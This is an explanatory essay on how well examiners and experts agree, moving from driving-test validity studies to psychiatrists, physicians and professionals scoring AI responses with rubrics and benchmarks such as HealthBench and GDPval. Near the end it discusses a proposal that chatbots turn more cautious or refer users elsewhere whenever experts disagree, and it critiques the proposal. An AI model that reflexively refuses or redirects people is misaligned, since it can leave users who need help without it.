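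In *Accident liability of novice drivers* (1998), West and Hall distinguish driving skill from driving style. They studied 809 British learners under 20. Before the test, they collected ratings from the learners and their instructors, and they later asked those who passed first time about accidents over the next year. The factors associated with passing overlapped only a little with those associated with accidents. For example, more confident learners were more likely to pass, but confidence had no clear relation to accidents. Learners with a more positive attitude to breaking traffic rules had more accidents relative to the miles they drove.

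The instructors' ratings had some predictive value. Among people who drove the same distance, those rated as careful decision-makers and socially responsible had fewer accidents in the next year. Like examiners, instructors are experts judging behavior, but they see a learner for many hours, often when the learner isn't trying to impress anyone. This suggests that the problem is partly how little an examiner sees, not only how well experts can judge.

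West and Hall also combined the learners' attitude to breaking the rules, their rating of how safe they would be, and the instructor's rating of how good a driver they would become into one score. The quarter of learners with the worst scores had five times as many accidents in the first six months as the quarter with the best. That would predict accidents far better than any road test, but West and Hall seem to have chosen the three measures by looking at the same drivers' accidents. Such a score can do much worse on new people, as the Washington model did. Learners might also answer differently about their attitude to speeding if their licence depended on it.

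Some of the skills that examiners record don't distinguish drivers who pass from drivers who fail. Among the older New Zealanders whom Hoggarth and colleagues tested, 46% of those who passed had failed to check their blind spot when changing lanes, compared with 44% of those who failed. Driving too fast was also about equally common in both groups. Trouble with gears, right of way and choosing a safe gap in traffic distinguished the groups much better. The assessors had no fixed list of errors and made an overall judgment, so an error could be common without affecting the result.

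### A test that makes people practise

Baughan and Sexton reply that a test's main purpose is to make learners practise. They call this "consequential" validity, meaning that the test has its intended effect, even if it sorts test-takers poorly.

This argument makes the follow-up studies weaker evidence against the test. If every learner practised until they were good enough, the remaining differences between drivers would be small, and test results would hardly predict crashes. A successful test could therefore look useless in a study that compares drivers with each other. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare places or periods with and without the test.

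But the argument works only if the practice makes people safer, and the evidence for that is mixed. NHTSA, America's road-safety agency, considers it logical that harder tests lead to more preparation and then to safer driving, but describes the research as limited and unclear. Walshe and colleagues mention a 1983 trial of driver training in Georgia. A later reanalysis found that the training had reduced crashes by 13% in the first six months, but that the benefit didn't last for one to two years. A review that the National Academies cite found that traditional driver education has little or no effect on crashes.

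Ohio's figures are more encouraging. Applicants under 18 there must take lessons, practise for 50 hours and hold a permit for six months, while 18-year-olds can skip all of this. Those licensed at 16 or 17 had fewer crashes than those licensed at 18. But people who get a licence at 16 may differ from those who wait, and the younger drivers also faced restrictions on when and how they could drive. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* describes a randomized trial in Pennsylvania that should give a clearer answer. The trial will assign 999 learners aged 16 and 17 to professional lessons, online hazard training or an unrelated safety course, and follow them for six months after they get a licence.

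When Britain extended the part of the driving test in which candidates drive independently, DVSA relied partly on a trial with 4,300 learners. The trial studied their experiences of learning to drive and their attitudes to driving and the risk of a collision. This made sense to study if the aim was to change how people prepare, but better attitudes don't guarantee fewer crashes.

Wisconsin came closest to finding out what happens without a road test. The state let 16- and 17-year-olds skip the test from May 2020 until the end of 2023 if a parent or sponsor signed a waiver, according to the University of Maryland School of Law. The teenagers still had to complete their training, drive at least 50 hours under supervision and go six months without a violation. The local news outlet WTAQ reported that 87% of eligible drivers chose the waiver. The head of the state's DMV said those who took the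 test had a 6% higher crash rate and a 19% higher conviction rate than those who skipped it.

This doesn't mean that taking a road test makes people worse drivers. Some test-takers had violations that disqualified them from the waiver, and others may have had parents who weren't confident enough to sign. Still, if the test had kept many dangerous teenagers off the road, we would expect the waiver group to do noticeably worse, unless the careful ones had mostly chosen the waiver. The state's transport department wanted to make the programme permanent, but the legislature let it end, the television station TMJ4 reported. One person the station interviewed could think of a handful of students who had got a licence when they shouldn't have.

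Wisconsin kept the required practice and removed only the road test. If Baughan and Sexton are right that practice matters most, dropping the test there should have done little harm. Dropping it might do much more harm in Britain, where the law doesn't require any practice and the test is the main reason learners get some.

### Hazard perception and virtual driving tests

Licensing agencies can also test skills that rarely come up on a short drive. In a hazard perception test, candidates watch film clips from a driver's point of view and respond when they notice a danger developing, such as a child about to step into the road. Every candidate can see the same clips and a computer can score the responses, so disagreements between examiners don't affect the results. The test also includes dangers that an examiner couldn't safely arrange on a real drive.

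The National Academies call hazard perception the only part of driver testing with evidence of a link to safety. SWOV, the Dutch road-safety research institute, more cautiously reports that new drivers' crash risk fell slightly after Britain introduced a hazard perception test, whereas a written theory test had made no difference to crashes. It also cites Australian research in which people who passed a hazard perception test had 25% fewer crashes than people who didn't.

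Boufous and colleagues allow a more direct comparison because the same drivers had taken both kinds of test. Those who had failed the hazard perception test at least twice were 1.83 times as likely to crash as those who had passed first time, almost the same as the 1.79 for four failures on the road test. This suggests that two hazard perception failures are about as informative as four road-test failures, but both estimates are imprecise, and the two results may be equally rare.

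In Washington, hazard perception was only weakly related to risky driving. Learners who did better on questions about rear-end collisions were less likely to be in the highest-risk group, but this barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). Scores on curves and intersections were not significantly related to being in that group.

The Washington researchers also trained some of the learners to spot hazards. This group's average test score rose from 39% to 63%, while the other group's rose from 38% to 40%. It is unclear whether the training also made them drive more safely. Phone use increased in both groups, but the trained group's increase was smaller by about 17 events per 100 miles. Speeding fell in both groups, but the trained group's decrease was smaller by about two events per 100 miles. The report's summary mentions only the phone-use result.

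A virtual driving test puts people in simulated situations that often lead to serious crashes, while software records how they steer, brake and accelerate. In *Novel use of a virtual driving assessment to classify driver skill*, Walshe, Elliott and colleagues used 33,249 such tests in Ohio to sort new drivers into four classes, from "No Issues" to "Major Issues with Aggression". Drivers in the two worst classes had higher than average odds of failing the road test. This shows that the two tests measure some of the same things, but if the road test predicts crashes poorly, agreement with it is only weak evidence that the virtual test predicts them well.

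A later study, *Driving Skills at Licensure and Time to First Crash* (2023), therefore used police-reported crashes. It followed 16,914 new drivers under 25. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, these drivers had taken the virtual test on the same day they passed the road test.

| Test | Comparison | Crash risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road test, Ohio | Each extra failure | 8% higher | 5% to 12% higher |
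| Road test, New South Wales | Four or more failures, against none | 79% higher | 20% to 165% higher |
| Hazard perception, New South Wales | Two or more failures, against none | 83% higher | 27% to 163% higher |
| Virtual test, Ohio | Worst class, against average | 11% higher | 1% to 22% higher |
| Virtual test, Ohio | Best class, against average | 10% lower | 6% to 13% lower |

We can't rank the tests by these percentages, because the comparisons differ. Someone who has failed four times is a much more extreme case than someone who has failed once. A fair comparison would require giving the same people all three tests and counting the crashes among the worst 10% on each.

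The virtual test's results are still notable because everyone in the study had just passed the road test, so the examiners' pass results couldn't distinguish safer drivers from riskier ones. Drivers in the virtual test's worst class had about 23% more crash risk than those in its best. But one of the researchers helped invent the technology and partly owns the company that sells it, so an independent study would be valuable. The test was also no better a guide to crash risk than the age at which drivers got their licence. Those who got it at 18 had a crash risk 16% above average, compared with 11% for the worst class on the virtual test.

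## How far experts agree when they rate AI responses

Studies of how well experts agree when they rate AI responses have produced very different results. These experts often have only a short rubric and what their own profession has taught them, whereas driving examiners in one country all learn the same official standard.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three board-certified psychiatrists scored chatbots' responses to invented messages from people in distress. The messages covered risks such as suicide, self-harm, delusions and eating disorders, and ranged from mild to severe. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of them. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising on examples. They then scored every response from 1 to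 5 on eight items, working alone and without knowing which model had written it.

| Item | Intraclass correlation, one rater | Intraclass correlation, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
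| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

Jafari and colleagues use a guideline under which an intraclass correlation below 0.40 is poor. All eight items had poor correlations for a single rater, and two still did when the scores of all three raters were averaged. The correlation was lowest for the boundaries item, on how clearly a response explains the limits of what an AI can do.

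The scores were closer together than these coefficients suggest. Jafari and colleagues measured how far the three scores for a response typically lay from their average, which ranged from 0.46 points for responses about ADHD to 0.60 for responses about hallucinations and suicide. If two psychiatrists give a response 4 and the third gives it 5, the distance is 0.44, so on a typical item one psychiatrist was a little more than one point away from the other two. As with California's drivers, the coefficients can still be very low if the responses hardly differ in quality. All four chatbots write fluent, cautious advice, and the psychiatrists' average scores were between 3.6 and 4.2, so a lack of variety probably explains part of the low agreement.

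Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most about the most dangerous situations. The psychiatrists probably did disagree more about suicide than about ADHD, but only by 0.14 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26).

### Strict and lenient psychiatrists

Much of the disagreement came from some psychiatrists scoring more strictly than others. Psychiatrist A averaged 4.19 over all items, B 3.76 and C 3.64. When A and C scored the same thing, A's score was higher 52% of the time, C's was higher 15% of the time, and their scores were equal the rest of the time.

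On boundaries, A's average was 1.69 points higher than C's. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, while A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. A gap like this can make alpha negative, because alpha compares how much raters differ on the same response with how much scores differ in general. If one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, they would differ by two points every time, while two scores picked at random would be equal about half the time. Alpha would be about −1, even though the raters never disagreed about which of two responses was better.

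C thought hardly any of the responses were good enough, so C's scores contain almost no information about which were better. The −0.20 for boundaries therefore doesn't mean that A liked the responses that C disliked.

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists explained how they had rated the responses. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed those that couldn't. B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would lead the person to close the chat. C emphasised cultural context, because advice that suits one community may be wrong for another.

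These outlooks explain the boundary scores well. C gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional, and was surprised by how few did. C wanted this reminder because a chatbot can't know how isolated its user is or who else they might consult. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and wasn't presented as therapy.

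The outlooks explain the harm scores less well. C's averages on the two harm items were 4.73 and 4.78, the highest of the three psychiatrists. These scores seem much more likely to mean that C found the responses almost harmless than that C found them very harmful. Jafari and colleagues write that 5 was the best score on every item, and it is hard to believe that nearly every response from four mainstream chatbots was about as harmful as the scale allows. But they also take high scores on the harm items to mean more harm, and conclude that C was consistently the most critical. If C did find the responses almost harmless, then C was strict about disclaimers and empathy but lenient about harm, and "cultural context" doesn't obviously predict that combination.

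The psychiatrists also seem to have interpreted the items differently. Psychiatrist B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, so B treated them almost as one quality. Psychiatrist C's correlated at only 0.05, partly because C's scores for boundaries hardly varied. Across the raters, scores for severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, so the psychiatrists barely distinguished the two.

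### Experts on empathy

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) reports much closer agreement among three communication experts, who also co-wrote the paper. Two were senior professors, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. They read 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. People wrote all the supportive messages, so the study is about judging empathy in general, not judging AI.

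The conversations came from four collections, each with its own questions, for a total of 21 questions. Each expert rated 50 conversations from each collection on that collection's questions, giving 1,050 ratings per expert. Kumar and colleagues calculated weighted kappa for each pair of experts. The median kappa across the questions was 0.58.

| What the experts judged | Weighted kappa, lowest to highest pair |
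|---|---|
| Explores the person's experiences and feelings | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| Gives practical advice | 0.69 to 0.81 |
| Encourages the person to say more | 0.62 to 0.73 |
| Shifts the focus to the supporter | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| Would make the person feel understood | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.35 to 0.51 |
| Paraphrases to show understanding | 0.37 to 0.47 |
| Communicates an understanding of the person's feelings | 0.26 to 0.62 |
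| Validates the person's emotions | 0.25 to 0.58 |
| Is easy to understand | 0.11 to 0.41 |

The experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed less when they had to infer what the supporter meant or how the other person would feel. Similarly, examiners for California's road test agreed about shoulder checks during a lane change but not about whether a driver was watching the road ahead. The agreement figures for "easy to understand" may instead be low because most of the messages were easy to understand, so there were few differences for the experts to agree about.

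Some of the questions also overlapped so much that they hardly count as separate evidence. One collection had nine questions about how supported the person would feel. For eight of them, at least 90% of the variation in an expert's answers could be predicted from that expert's answers to the other questions in the set. An expert who thought a message would make the person feel "seen" nearly always thought it would make them feel "accepted" too.

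Shared training and a wider range of messages may explain why these experts agreed about empathy when the psychiatrists didn't. The communication experts had less preparation for the task, just a brief overview and the questions, but the junior scholar had trained with one of the professors and may have learned to judge messages in a similar way. For three of the collections, Kumar and colleagues also deliberately included some of the best- and worst-rated conversations. It is easier to agree that a thoughtful reply is better than a careless one than to agree on how to rank two polished chatbot replies.

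Untrained raters agreed with the experts much less, with a median weighted kappa of 0.33, and gave higher scores on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, a supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something that happens to everyone. One of four paid online raters agreed, but the others thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more, or showed understanding.

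Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, with a median agreement of 0.60. The comparison slightly favors the AI because Kumar and colleagues compared its scores with the median of the three experts' scores, which is steadier than one person's score and therefore easier to match.

In one collection, the people who had asked for support also rated how the reply made them feel. On six questions, the untrained raters matched these ratings better than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suggest that both the untrained raters and the people seeking support may have given generous scores out of politeness, which would make their scores similar without any deeper agreement. Even so, the questions were about whether a reply would make the person feel understood, and the experts agreed far more with each other than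 with that person.

### Experts who disagree with themselves

The psychiatrists scored each response only once, so we can't tell how many of their scores would have changed on another day. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from nine experts, three in language technology and six from the IT industry. They scored AI-written business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness, and scored some of the proposals again about three months later. The second time, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one.

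No score moved by more than one point, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. Lin and colleagues don't say how many scores there were, and the percentages would fit as few as eight (three unchanged, two lower and three higher). The result is a good reason to run a larger retest, but it doesn't show how consistent experts usually are.

Most of the study measures how well a language model can learn to imitate each expert. Lin and colleagues used a small model from 2024, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and counted how often it gave exactly the expert's score. Without any examples, it matched one expert 34% of the time and another 2%. After further training on an expert's own scores, it matched between 22% and 46%. If experts really do change more than half their scores within three months, 46% may be about as often as an expert would match their own earlier scores.

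Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to describe their criteria, and tried to build these into the model by editing it directly. For seven of the nine experts, the model matched their scores less often with the stated criteria added than with information about their background alone. Experts may not be able to put their judgment fully into words, or they may have been rationalising, since they wrote down their criteria after scoring the proposals. But the editing method was designed for correcting facts, and a small model may be bad at applying a page of criteria. A fairer test would give the criteria to a stronger model as instructions.

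If the experts were rationalising, the psychiatrists may have been too, because they also explained their scores only after giving them. C's account of the boundaries scores is convincing because it predicts almost exactly what C did, but no similar evidence supports the broader descriptions of the three outlooks.

The model's accuracy also varied by quality, averaging 36% for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to innovativeness being more subjective. However, before any editing the model matched just 1.2% of the innovativeness scores, which is worse than random guessing on a ten-point scale. The model was therefore probably using a different part of the scale from the experts, for instance by rating everything as innovative. That would be a difference in severity, which is weak evidence of how subjective innovativeness is.

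### Professionals judging work in their own field

For *GDPval*, people with experience in 44 occupations compared AI systems' work with a human professional's, and either chose the one they preferred or called it a tie. The work included legal documents, financial spreadsheets and engineering designs. Three people graded each piece of AI work, and any two of them agreed 70.8% of the time on average.

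This isn't quite an ordinary percentage. A grader's verdict *H* is 1 for preferring the AI's work, 0 for preferring the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and the agreement between two graders is

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

A pair of graders scores 1 if they pick the same winner, 0.5 if one picks a winner and the other calls a tie, and 0 if they pick opposite winners. The agreement figure would be lower without the half marks.

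The 70.8% should be compared with the agreement expected by chance, which depends on how often the AI wins. Suppose graders prefer the human's work 50% of the time, prefer the AI's 40% of the time, and call the other 10% ties. Two graders choosing at random in these proportions would agree 51% of the time by this measure, so 70.8% would correspond to a weighted kappa of about 0.40. The Norwegian examiners in Moss agreed on 72% of candidates, with a kappa of 0.42, so the two groups may have been about equally consistent.

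If the AI were much weaker, graders might prefer the human's work 85% of the time and the AI's 10%, with 5% ties. Random choices in those proportions would agree 78% of the time, so 70.8% would be worse than chance. Agreement in *GDPval* was highest for the weakest models. The researchers think this is because the weaker models' work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. That is probably true, but the percentage would have risen even if the graders had judged no better.

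An automated grader agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time, five percentage points less often than the professionals agreed with each other. If chance agreement is 51%, kappa is 0.30 for the grader and 0.40 for the professionals, so the grader achieved only about three-quarters as much agreement beyond chance.

Agreement may also be a little too high because the graders could sometimes guess who had done the work. The researchers removed the models' names from the files but did not change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Two graders who both distrust AI could agree because they both marked down work they recognized as AI-written.

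Many evaluations of professional work don't report how far graders agreed. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In October 2026, it gave 11 tasks to six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models each met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee, but they don't mention how many people graded each piece of work or whether a second grader agreed. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), again found that no model met the standard for employees.

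A different grader would probably not change the October verdict, because a model that meets 65% of the criteria falls far short of 100%. But whether two models with similar scores are judged equally good could easily depend on who graded them.

Researchers have for years done a poor job of reporting how well raters agree. Jafari and colleagues, citing a 2023 review by Casper and colleagues, note that most of the major papers on training models with human feedback omit this information.

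### Why the figures aren't comparable

Agreement was measured as a percentage for the professionals (70.8%), a kappa for the communication experts (0.58) and an intraclass correlation for the psychiatrists (0.09 to 0.30). These measures can differ widely even for the same scores, so the results don't show which group agreed most.

Suppose one rater gives a third of a large set of responses a 3, a third a 4 and a third a 5, and a second rater always gives one point less.

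| Statistic | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 |
| Scores within one point | 100% |
| Weighted kappa (squared differences) | 0.57 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.57 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) | 0.45 |
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Plain kappa | −0.29 |

A researcher could honestly report that these raters agree perfectly or that they never agree.

The same thing happens with real ratings. The psychiatrists' intraclass correlation for empathy was 0.20, while their alpha was −0.02. Kumar and colleagues give another example with the F1 score, which combines the share of a rater's labels that are correct with the share of cases deserving a label that get it. When they treated the experts' median rating as correct, individual experts averaged 64 out of 100 on the collection with a three-point scale and only 32 on the one with a seven-point scale. But their average weighted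 kappa was lower on the three-point collection, at 0.46 against 0.60. F1 counts a 6 instead of a 7 as wrong, and a scale with more points leaves more room for such near misses.

Comparisons between studies are safer when the studies use the same statistic, but the mix of responses still matters as much as it did for drivers. Ideally, a reader would have the raw scores, or at least a table of how often each pair of raters gave each combination of scores.

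### Slips, unclear instructions and different standards

A low coefficient shows only that experts gave different scores. What to do about it depends on why.

Suppose a chatbot urges a suicidal user to call a crisis line but never mentions that it is an AI. One psychiatrist gives it a 4 for boundaries and another gives it a 2. The second psychiatrist may have made a slip, such as missing the sentence about the crisis line because they were tired. Or the instructions may have been unclear, if the rubric asked for "clarity about limitations" and the second psychiatrist didn't realise that recommending outside help was supposed to count. Or both may have read every word and understood the rubric but applied different standards, because the second thinks that a chatbot should always tell vulnerable people what it is.

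Averaging raters' scores works well for reducing the effect of slips, as long as the slips are independent and as likely to raise the score as to lower it. The average of four raters' scores then has half the typical error of a single rater's score.

Averaging doesn't work when experts have different standards. If half of all psychiatrists would give a response a 4 and the other half a 2, the average of a large panel is close to 3, a score that none of them would give. If a developer happens to recruit four strict psychiatrists for every lenient one, the average is 2.4. Hiring more people in the same proportions makes the average more precise, but it still depends on whom the developer hired as well as how good the response is. An unclear instruction has the same effect, because the average then depends on how many raters interpret the instruction each way.

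The usual formulas don't distinguish between these causes. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging the ratings of about 42 psychiatrists would raise the reliability of the boundaries score from 0.09 to 0.80. Another panel of 42 would then rank the responses similarly, but this would only show that the profession's average opinion is stable. The psychiatrists could be as divided as before about whether a chatbot needs to identify itself.

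Researchers can find out why experts disagree. Having each expert score some responses twice without warning gives an estimate of how common slips are, since slips should make an expert's two scores differ. If clearer wording or a short discussion settles a disagreement between experts, the cause was probably the instructions or something that one rater had missed. Disagreements that come from different standards should remain after both.

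*Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) describes a study by Nahum and colleagues in which two experts checked whether AI-written texts were consistent with the facts they were based on. The examples were mainly ones where AI models' judgments differed from the existing labels. The experts' kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after they discussed each disagreement. The second figure doesn't measure independent agreement, because the experts had influenced each other's answers. But whether a summary contradicts its source is usually a question with a right answer, and one expert can point to a sentence that the other overlooked.

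Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion would have brought their psychiatrists to agree, because one of them would have had to give up a clinical philosophy. B said in an interview that there is no objective test for a good response.

For the boundaries item, this seems only partly right. The rubric could have stated that a response must say it comes from an AI to score above 2. A could have applied that rule accurately while thinking it too strict. So some of the disagreement came from instructions that left the question open. A clearer rubric would have made the scores agree even if the psychiatrists still disagreed about what chatbots should do.

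Developers can avoid some differences in severity by asking raters which of two responses is better, since a strict rater and a lenient one may still choose the same response. Thomas and colleagues cite two experiments by Henkel and Hills with pupils' work. When raters compared two answers instead of putting each in a category, alpha rose from 0.66 to 0.80 for reading comprehension and from 0.70 to 0.78 for reading aloud. But comparison can't help when raters care about different things. If one response is warm and the other has a clear disclaimer, B and C might well choose differently.

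### One label or several

If experts have different standards, averaging their ratings into a single label hides who would object to a response and why. Jafari and colleagues therefore propose that experts describe their clinical outlook before they start rating, and that datasets record this outlook with each score. They want the AI system to behave more cautiously or refer the case to a person where experts disagree most, as the experts did about suicide. Lin and colleagues similarly suggest that automated evaluators give several plausible judgments instead of one score.

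Another option is to ask for several labels, each with its own standard. In a study that Thomas and colleagues describe, Arhin and colleagues labelled possibly toxic messages in three ways. The first label depended only on whether the message contained offensive words, the second allowed for context, and the third depended on how the message would come across if a member of the group it mentioned had written it. Raters no longer had to decide which of these "toxic" really means. But agreement didn't always improve, so separating the standards doesn't make each one easy to apply.

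A developer who keeps all three psychiatrists' scores still has to decide what the chatbot should do when they disagree. Its reply to a suicidal person, for example, either includes a reminder that it is an AI or doesn't. An examiner likewise can't just tell a candidate that experts are divided. A system that gets more cautious whenever experts disagree in effect sides with the most cautious expert. This may be a mistake too, because a chatbot that keeps referring people elsewhere could drive away someone who has no one else to talk to.

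Still, it helps to keep the scores separate until the decision, so that people can see what they are choosing. Jafari and colleagues point out that averaging is a policy, although it looks neutral. The average of A's and C's scores implies a position on disclaimers that neither holds and nobody chose. With separate scores, a crisis service could adopt the strict rule and defend it. The choice is harder for a general chatbot, because the developer doesn't know whether the next user is curious or desperate.

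Licensing agencies have already made this kind of choice. British examiners may disagree about whether 15 driving faults are too many for a safe driver, but DVSA has settled the question, so their opinions shouldn't affect the result. This is one reason we can't take the gap between the Californian examiners and the psychiatrists as evidence that driving is easier to judge than therapy. The examiners had a pass mark, a list of errors and colleagues who had learned the same rules, while the psychiatrists had a new rubric and 90 minutes of practice.

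Agreement among examiners is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. Longer training would probably have made the psychiatrists agree better, but Jafari and colleagues kept it short because they feared measuring conformity instead of independent judgment. Thomas and colleagues warn that raters who share a bias can agree on poor labels. Germany's examiners agreed much better about filmed drives after months of using the new system, but nobody checked whether their judgments had become more accurate. Two well-trained Californian examiners could agree every time that a driver had stopped too far from the line and still learn nothing about who drives safely.

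## Rubrics for scoring AI responses

The three psychiatrists scored every chatbot response on the same eight broad scales, and they disagreed partly because they understood the scales differently. A more specific method uses a separate rubric for each request. An expert lists what a response should and shouldn't contain, as statements that are either true or false of a response. Each criterion gets points based on its importance, with negative points for things to avoid. A person or, more often, a language model then marks each criterion as met or not met. For *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), people wrote an average of 10 criteria for each general request and 18 for each expert problem in science or maths.

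The usual score is

score = points from all the criteria met / total of the positive points

and a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose a parent writes that their two-month-old has a temperature of 38.5°C and asks whether ibuprofen is safe. Response A advises against ibuprofen, lists danger signs, explains how to feed the baby and take her temperature, and suggests calling a doctor if the fever lasts another day. Response B says only that a doctor must see the baby today, because a fever at this age can mean a serious infection. A paediatrician has written this invented rubric:

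| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a doctor must see the baby today | 10 | Not met | Met |
| Advises against ibuprofen at this age | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Lists danger signs, such as trouble breathing | 4 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends frequent feeds | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Explains how to take a baby's temperature | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Gives a dose of ibuprofen | −8 | Not met | Not met |
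| Score | | 15/25 = 60% | 10/25 = 40% |

Response A wins, although a parent who follows it may wait a day too long.

Now suppose a second paediatrician thinks advice on home care is irrelevant and writes a rubric with only the first two criteria. Response A gets 5 out of 15 (33%) and Response B gets 10 out of 15 (67%), so the ranking reverses. Careful raters would probably agree on every mark under either rubric. Their agreement shows that they apply a rubric consistently, but not whether another expert would have written a similar one.

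### HealthBench

The best-known benchmark of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 medical conversations with about 48,000 scoring criteria. GPT-4.1 scores the responses.

Most of the criteria apply to only one conversation each, but 34 "consensus criteria" apply to many. One, for example, is whether a response states an emergency referral clearly. To measure agreement, OpenAI had 186 physicians judge whether responses met these 34 criteria, usually with two physicians per case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 judgments and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

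The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two of them marking at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²). Pairs agreed in about 78% of cases, which gives a kappa of about 0.38, close to the Norwegian examiners' 0.42. OpenAI's figures for agreement between physicians are lower, at 55% to 75%, presumably because it calculated them differently.

Unlike the psychiatrists, the physicians differed little in severity, which explained only 2.4% of the variance in their marks. Yes-or-no criteria may leave less room for a generally strict or lenient rater. Another 15.8% came from some criteria being harder to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% includes both noise in the physicians' judgments of particular cases and differences in how good the responses were. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret all of it as noise, which is too pessimistic, because their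 calculation has no separate term for response quality. For yes-or-no marks, the variance due to disagreement is half the share of pairs that differ. Since 22% of pairs differed, disagreement accounts for 0.11 of a total variance of 0.18, or about 61%. So roughly 20 percentage points of the 81.8% are differences between responses that the physicians agreed about.

Some of the disagreement seems avoidable. When a conversation lacked important context or was ambiguously worded, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Better-written conversations should help, but probably not much, since this avoidable uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variance in disagreement.

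To check the automated grader, OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's marks with the physicians' using macro F1. This is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met", so a grader can't do well by marking nearly everything as met. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports almost the same result, 0.707, from a repeat on 3,000 of the cases. If the grader and the physicians mark "met" equally often, there is a simple conversion:

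kappa = 2 × macro F1 − 1

This gives about 0.42, so GPT-4.1 agreed with a physician about as well as another physician did. Its marks are therefore a reasonable substitute for one physician's, but physicians often disagreed with each other's marks.

These results also cover only the 34 shared criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench's rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, and 85% of the criteria it applied were specific to one conversation. Physicians may agree more about those, because checking whether a response mentions a particular drug is easier than judging whether it is suitably cautious.

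### When two experts write the rubric

Experts don't agree on how long a medical rubric should be. HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor to HealthBench, has 525 cases based on clinicians' questions and adjusts its scores for response length (*InclusionMed*, 2026). It averages about two criteria per case, compared with 11 in HealthBench, according to *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026). The Chinese benchmark *ClinConsensus* (2026) has exactly 30 per case, because medical experts found that shorter lists missed important content and longer ones gave too much weight to minor details.

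The wording of criteria can also cause problems. In *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29.6% of HealthBench Professional's criteria for combining several requirements, which leaves graders unsure how to score a response that meets only some of them. It flagged 65.4% as misaligned or too rigid. These figures come from one model, but they are high enough that physicians should check them.

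Researchers can test how much the choice of rubric author matters by having two experts write rubrics for the same case. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) did this for 823 medical encounters, most of them real, in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*. For each encounter, two clinicians independently each wrote a rubric, typically with five criteria, for the notes that an AI system should add to the patient's record. An AI scorer then used each rubric to rank ten notes about the same encounter, and the researchers repeated this for seven versions of the system.

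They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of notes that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The median was between 0.38 and 0.57, depending on the version. Ignoring ties, this means the two clinicians' rubrics ordered 69% to 79% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. But when the AI scorer applied the same rubric to the same note twice, the scores were usually identical and differed by only 1.5 points out of 100 on average. A developer who checked only the repeated scores would have thought the evaluation almost perfectly reliable.

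The comparison isn't quite even, because one AI scorer repeated its own work, while two people wrote the rubrics. A second AI scorer might well have differed more from the first than the first did from itself, since the German driving examiners gave stable ratings of filmed drives but disagreed with each other.

The measured agreement between clinicians could be too high or too low. They could start from a ready-made draft, and every rubric had to include a criterion on completeness and one on repetition, which would make the rubrics more alike. But the later versions of the system wrote notes with a median score of about 95%, and ten good notes are hard to rank consistently with any two rubrics. Canvas Medical, which makes the system, paid for the study.

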